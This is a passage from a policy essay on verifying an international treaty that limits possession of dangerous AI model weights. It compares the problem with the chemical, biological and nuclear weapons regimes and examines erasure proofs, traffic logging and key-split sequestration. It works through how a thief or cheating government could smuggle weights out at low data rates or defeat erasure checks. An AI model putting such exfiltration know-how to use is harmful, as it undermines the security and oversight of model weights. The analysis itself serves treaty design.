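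The plan would also give thieves more laboratories to steal from. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists four principles, one of which is to let several companies in several countries reach comparable capability, so that no one company or country becomes too powerful. If, for example, each laboratory had an independent 2 percent chance of having its model stolen each year, the chance of at least one theft over ten years would be about 33 percent with two laboratories and 80 percent with eight.

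### Chemical, biological and nuclear bans

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the most complete ban on possessing a type of weapon. Members may not develop, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and must declare and destroy any they have. By July 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

The convention also deals with a definition problem similar to the one for AI. Chlorine is used to purify water but has also been used to kill soldiers, so the convention defines a weapon partly by its purpose. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted use and its type and quantity suit that use. It also lists particular chemicals for closer monitoring. An AI treaty could similarly name certain models and add a general clause to cover their descendants.

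Secret stocks have been a harder problem. Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Members had the right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in Syria, but according to Scher, no member has ever used this right. Investigators learned that the ban had failed from the deaths and from sarin in samples from the attack. But a cyberattack using a stolen model might look like the work of skilled hackers or of another model.

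The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans possession but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

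The Soviet Union kept this large program secret for more than fifteen years under a treaty that clearly forbade it. Other members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. A stolen model would be easier to hide, since it would need perhaps ten people and could not cause an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence that a possession limit without inspections would not stop a determined government.

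Nuclear inspectors rely on accounting, which works because uranium can't be in two places at once. They add what entered a plant to what was there at the start, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. Any shortfall is "material unaccounted for". If a spy copies a model, the laboratory has one set of weights before the theft and one afterwards, so the accounts balance. Inspectors would instead have to track data leaving the building, so the evidence would come from the victim's network and not from the thief's territory.

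### Stopping before a dangerous model exists

A treaty could avoid most of these difficulties by stopping development before anyone had trained a model dangerous enough to ban. This is central to the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would limit training well below the point where models might become dangerous. If every country obeyed the limit, there would be no dangerous models to steal, and the treaty would not need to limit possession.

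Governments have sometimes banned weapons before they were in widespread use. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, noting that it forbids using or transferring the weapons but doesn't stop a country from making or testing them. An AI treaty would also have to stop countries from making dangerous models, since one could be enough to cause a disaster.

A training ban would probably come too late to prevent models with dangerous hacking abilities, because OpenAI's Astra has already reached the company's Critical threshold for hacking. A ban signed now would stop laboratories from training models that hack better, but Astra's weights would still be on OpenAI's servers.

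It is less clear whether the chance has passed for AI research. Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign in August 2025 that it had, and the models Epoch AI tested in November 2026 still fell short of its standard for an employee. Scher wrote in June 2026 that humans still mattered in the process, but expected AI systems to do a substantial share of the work, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement took effect.

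One reader of *AI 2040* wants a complete ban on new models but would let people keep using those already in wide use, since they probably won't lead to a loss of human control. This is reasonable for public models, which people have tested for months, but it doesn't cover the stronger models that laboratories keep private and that a thief would most want.

Negotiations may also take too long. The United States and the Soviet Union produced drafts of a non-proliferation treaty in 1965, and the final version took effect in 1970. At that pace, an AI treaty begun now would take effect around the end of 2031, three years after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. Negotiators would then probably need a possession limit, despite its weaknesses.

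A temporary freeze could come sooner than a treaty. In late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty, and none tested again until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. A similar pause in large training runs would give negotiators time while keeping laboratories from building more dangerous models that could be stolen. It would have to begin before a laboratory trained a model that could automate AI research, because a later pause would leave that model open to theft.

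## Could anyone prove that weights had been deleted or locked away?

A possession limit would require a government to get rid of any banned model it held, and the other parties would want proof. An inspector can watch an engineer erase one copy of the weights from a server, but that does not prove that no other copies exist.

Nuclear inspectors check whether a government's declaration is correct, meaning that the government has what it listed, and complete, meaning that it left nothing out. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former inspectors recall arguing over whether correctness already implied completeness before they settled on the two words. When a government claims to have deleted a model, the claim is correct if the copies it listed are gone and complete if there were no others.

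### Proving that a machine is empty

An inspector can't rely on a list of the files on a machine, because the owner's software produces the list. A proof of secure erasure gets around this by filling the machine's memory with something else. Random data can't be compressed, so a memory full of it has no room for a model. The procedure has four steps:

1. The inspector finds out how much memory the machine has and cuts its connections to other machines.
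2. The inspector sends enough fresh random data to fill that memory.
3. The machine writes the data over whatever it held before.
4. The inspector asks for the contents of locations chosen at random, and the machine has to answer within a short deadline.

Suppose the machine is a cluster of 16 H100s with 1,280 GB of memory, and its owner keeps the reference model's 1,000 GB of weights. That leaves room for only 280 GB of the random data, or 22 percent, so the machine can answer about one question in five. Its chance of answering ten in a row is about one in four million. Detecting a smaller remnant takes more questions. If the owner kept 1 GB of old data, the machine would have a 46 percent chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake, but only a 0.04 percent chance of answering 10,000.

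*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes the simplest scheme, in which the machine sends all the random data back. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces the idea to a 2010 protocol in which the machine instead returns a short code calculated from all the data. The last bits to arrive are the key for the calculation, so the machine can't start calculating until it has received everything.

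A full rack of AI servers can store about 500 TB, which would take two or three hours to send, according to samdorey's *Memory Wipes*. In samdorey's tests, the machine instead generated the data itself, using a method from *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). The inspector sends a short random number, and the machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each depending on earlier ones, until its memory is full. If the machine discarded a value to make room for something else, it would have to recalculate that value before the deadline. For the main memory, samdorey assumed a deadline of a thousandth of a second, long enough for the processor to do about 40,900 steps, and arranged the values so that recalculating any of them took at least 65,536 steps.

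The machine also has to calculate many values that it doesn't keep. One version of the test needed about 2,000 for every value it stored, and would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 GB. Dividing the memory into small blocks made the test much faster, and samdorey estimates that wiping the memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 servers would take 43 minutes. Wiping the tray's disks could take more than 24 hours. These times are short enough for a one-off deletion, but far too long for the check Clymer proposed, in which operators would erase their servers' memory every few minutes.

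### What the proof leaves out

A machine needs some working software to carry out the wipe, so a little of its memory is never wiped. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GB, about a thousandth of the stolen model. Engineers also have to find a way to wipe the network switches. The owner would have to wipe all the connected machines at once, or the weights could move from a machine that hadn't been wiped to one that had.

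A machine with a hidden connection could cheat by passing the questions to a helper. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so a helper up to nearly 100 km away might answer in time. Inspectors would have to check the cables and open the machine to look for memory the owner hadn't declared.

Some protocols can also prove only partial erasure. Gil-Pons and colleagues list one that can prove the erasure of only 1/32 of a device's memory, which would be 40 GB of the 1,280 GB in the example. They also distinguish this kind of erasure, designed to clear malicious software from cheap devices, from destroying data so thoroughly that a forensic laboratory couldn't recover it. Shredding would be safer for disks that had held a banned model.

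The largest gap in an erasure proof is that it covers only the machines inspectors examine. A popular model has many copies. If each group of 100 of the roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents serving OpenAI's users shared one set of weights, there would be 8,700 sets, plus backups and the copies on researchers' machines. Given a list, inspectors could in principle check every copy, but an erasure proof can't show that the list is complete.

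Deleting the finished weights may not be enough either, because developers regularly save partly trained models in case a run crashes. Starting from a version saved nine tenths of the way through the reference model's training, 10,000 H100s could finish the training in 12 days. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes a useful standard from the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons. Inspectors counted a part as destroyed if, among other tests, rebuilding it from the remains would be no faster or cheaper than making a new one. By that standard, a developer that kept a late saved version would not have destroyed the model.

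### How inspectors checked South Africa

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and much of a seventh, then dismantled them in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Inspectors could weigh and measure the large stock of highly enriched uranium it declared, but it was harder to establish that the country hadn't kept some back.

The inspectors worked out how much enriched uranium South Africa could have made. Enrichment separates natural uranium into a small enriched part and a large depleted part without creating or destroying any uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. The uranium-235 in the raw material should therefore equal the total in everything that came out. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) recounts that the team also compared the declared output with operating records and electricity use.

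The South African plant's uranium accounts didn't quite balance. Its managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had paid little attention to the depleted uranium, which they considered almost worthless. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1994) reports that the plant left about 370,000 kg of depleted uranium, of which 0.456 percent was uranium-235, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. That error equals about 263 kg of uranium-235, so a margin of two standard errors is about 526 kg. At 25 kg for a first bomb, that is enough for about 21 bombs. South African officials said publicly that the discrepancy was less than a fifth of that margin, or at most 105 kg.

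Inspectors reduced the discrepancy by going through thousands more records. In 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent, which is a judgement about probability, not a proof. Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was accounted for.

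They could do this much only because the plant had kept about 15 years of records, although the rules required only five. Inspectors took small samples of the paper, and laboratories in several countries dated the ink. One inspector recalls in the PNNL interviews that the writers' personal habits became recognisable after a while, and that nobody could have faked them.

South Africa destroyed most of its secret papers on its nuclear bombs in the week before it publicly admitted to the programme in March 1993. Inspectors checked what was left, then took truckloads of records into the desert and burned them. The team's leader concedes that there might have been copies. The inspectors could calculate the most uranium South Africa might have had, because its plant could make only so much, but they could not do the same for copies of drawings. Model weights pose the same problem. Computing records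 could show that a laboratory trained only three large models, but the laboratory could have copied each one many times without using a noticeable amount of electricity.

South Africa was also unusually cooperative, and even that doesn't guarantee that others will accept the result. Kelley points out that Iraq cooperated extensively in 2003 and that the IAEA thoroughly documented the absence of any nuclear programme there, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

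### Would a laboratory's logs be enough?

A laboratory could try to keep a record of everything that had left the building, in place of the balance used to account for uranium. If a model had existed in only one data centre, and less data had left than the weights take up, no complete copy could have gone out over the network. Cameras and searches would be needed to detect disks that people might carry out.

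*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to make such a record hard to fake. Devices on every cable into or out of the data centre would compute hashes of all the traffic and record the time. Inspectors would keep the hashes and could later demand the original data. The operator couldn't substitute harmless data, because its hash would not match. Laboratories could also protect their storage and access logs by giving inspectors a hash of each day's log. Otherwise the logs would be much easier to forge than South Africa's paper records, since a computer can generate years of consistent entries and inspectors would have no ink whose age they could test.

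The arithmetic is simple for a model that nobody outside has used, but harder once the model has customers. At the generous speed estimated earlier, 10,000 H100s running the reference model would send out about 29 MB of text a second, which would equal the size of the weights in under ten hours. Inspectors would then have to check that the text contained only answers. If rerunning the answers left 0.5 percent of the outgoing data where weights could be hidden, as in the earlier test, an intruder who controlled the whole service would still need about 80 days to smuggle out one copy.

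Logs also cover only the period since proper logging began. Logs that started with a treaty in 2029 would not show that a spy had copied a model in 2026. Older logs might help, but the laboratory designed them for its own purposes, and a skilled intruder may have altered them. Even perfect logs would show only that a copy had left the laboratory, not where it is now.

Logs are least useful when a model has been stolen, which is when the treaty would most depend on them. An honest laboratory can document every copy it made, but a government with a stolen model would declare that it never had one and would have no logs to hand over. Unlike in South Africa, inspectors would have no plant to examine. A developer's promise to delete a model can therefore be fairly convincing if monitoring began before training, but the same promise from a suspected thief proves almost nothing.

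### Locking a model away

Sequestration keeps the model but is meant to stop any government from using it alone. The parties would move the weights to a few guarded sites, encrypt them and erase every other declared copy. Each government would hold part of the key. The model would run only inside hardware that hides the weights from the site's staff, and data could leave only at a very low rate.

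The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 5. Draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at a height of 5 and has a slope chosen at random, say 3. The line's height is 8 one unit to the right of the axis, 11 at two units and 14 at three. Give one of these three points to the United States, one to China and one to a neutral country. Any two countries can draw the line and read the key where it crosses the axis. One country alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use a version of this arithmetic with enormous numbers, in which one share reveals nothing about the key.

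If any two of the three shares could unlock the model, neither Washington nor Beijing could unlock it alone, and neither could block its use for ever by refusing to cooperate. But the neutral country would hold the deciding share, so both would have a reason to bribe or threaten it. Requiring all three shares would remove that incentive, but a cheating government could then keep the model locked when its victim needed it by withholding its share.

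Splitting the key protects a stored file. To run the model, a computer has to reassemble the key and decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the computer might then copy them. Protected hardware enclosures are supposed to prevent this. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the operating system can't read the memory of a program running in one. The usual debugging tools don't work there, and the enclosure can produce a signed certificate that it is running the expected code.

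The second defence would be the limit on outgoing data, which would greatly restrict the model's use. To make copying the full two terabytes take 30 years, a site could send out only about 2 KB a second, enough text for 26 copies of the model each writing 20 tokens a second. A thief who first rounded the weights to one byte each would need only 15 years. If rerunning the answers worked as well as in the test, the site could safely send about 200 times as much text, enough for some 5,000 copies. A sequestered model could therefore help with medical research or act as a reserve, but could hardly serve a billion people.

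### Are the sites and hardware ready?

Scher and Thiergart think the most promising way to keep track of every running copy of a model is to confine the copies to a small number of monitored locations. They rate the feasibility of this as medium and describe it as straightforward apart from the security, which would have to hold against the site's own hosts. They suggest that governments work on the security together. They also want AI data centres to be separate from military bases, because a government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its bases.

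Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about the alternatives. Developers could encrypt a model so that only certain chips could decrypt it, but the chips might not be secure enough. A more speculative idea is to run one small part of the model, such as a single layer, at a monitored site and the rest anywhere, so that nobody could use the model unnoticed. This would work only if the missing part were very hard for outsiders to reproduce. Governments could also restrict nearly all the world's AI chips to approved models. Scher and Thiergart think this would be very difficult even for a model that needs more than 64 leading chips, and the reference model needs only 13.

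Engineers didn't design existing protected hardware for this purpose. MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private key from a current chip and use it to forge the chip's certificates. A government hosting a sequestered model would have those resources and physical access to the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that governments may not trust the chips' suppliers. China, for example, would be relying on security features designed by an American company.

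*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* proposes tamper-resistant additions to AI chips, with open designs that every party could inspect and rules that the parties could change only jointly. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 hardware mechanisms, finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that meter their own use, and another four years to deploy them widely. A programme started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Sequestration could probably start sooner because it needs special hardware at only a few sites.

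It also suggests that governments aim for hardware that reliably shows tampering, as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. This is a sensible standard for a chip that counts operations, because inspectors can respond to a broken seal. It is much less adequate for weights, because the host might already have the model by the time inspectors saw the broken seal.

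An early version would therefore have to depend on people and simple equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this approach to monitoring AI work. Its design keeps the critical security tasks in small, simple devices separate from the fast chips, and does not rely on seals or keys inside the hardware as the only defence. Guards from both governments could watch the room where the weights are locked away, as American and Chinese inspectors would in the draft treaty's declared facilities. This could work with today's technology, but one government's soldiers would still control the surrounding territory.

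### Deleting or keeping the model

Deleting weights, unlike sequestering them, leaves nothing to steal from the developer. It would also slow a government that left the treaty, which would need 117 days on 10,000 H100s to retrain the reference model but could run a sequestered one as soon as it defeated the locks. This difference would shrink as training methods improved.

A developer that deleted its weights would lose a product and perhaps the best tool for defending its country's networks. Deletion would also be dangerous if someone had already stolen the model. If an American laboratory destroyed its weights while China secretly kept a copy, only China would have the model. A government that suspected a theft would be unwise to delete, and it wouldn't know to hesitate if the theft had gone undetected. This is a serious objection to the proposal, in the LessWrong post on breakout time,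 to destroy GPT-6's weights as part of a pause.

Keeping the model would let the victim respond in kind if inspectors caught another party cheating. It might also help inspectors catch a cheater, since comparing a suspicious model with the original is the best way to show that it is a copy. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa, Iraq and Libya is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analysed. A laboratory that deleted its model could leave inspectors a record of the model's output probabilities on thousands of test questions. This record would be useless to a thief but should identify an exact copy, and perhaps a lightly altered one.

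Nuclear disarmament has used both approaches. South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-usable uranium under inspection and used it to make medical isotopes. Libya, which other governments trusted less, had to give up even a storage cylinder of uranium gas. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, where it was poorly secured. Sending weights to a safer country is different, because the sender still has them until it erases its own copies.

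Sequestration would put the weights in places everyone knew about. A few sites are easier to guard than thousands of servers, but each would hold something that several governments wanted badly, and one successful break-in could undo the arrangement. Like deletion, sequestration would also apply only to declared copies, leaving open whether a government had kept others.

Whether it is better to delete a model's weights or lock them away probably depends on how widely they have spread. If the model has run on several companies' clouds for months, locking the weights away is more sensible, because deletion would mean a large loss and might remove only the honest parties' copies. The case for deletion is strongest for an unreleased model that has never left one closely monitored site and that its developer considers too dangerous to use. The developer would lose less by destroying it, and the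 site's logs could give other governments good reason to believe it was gone.
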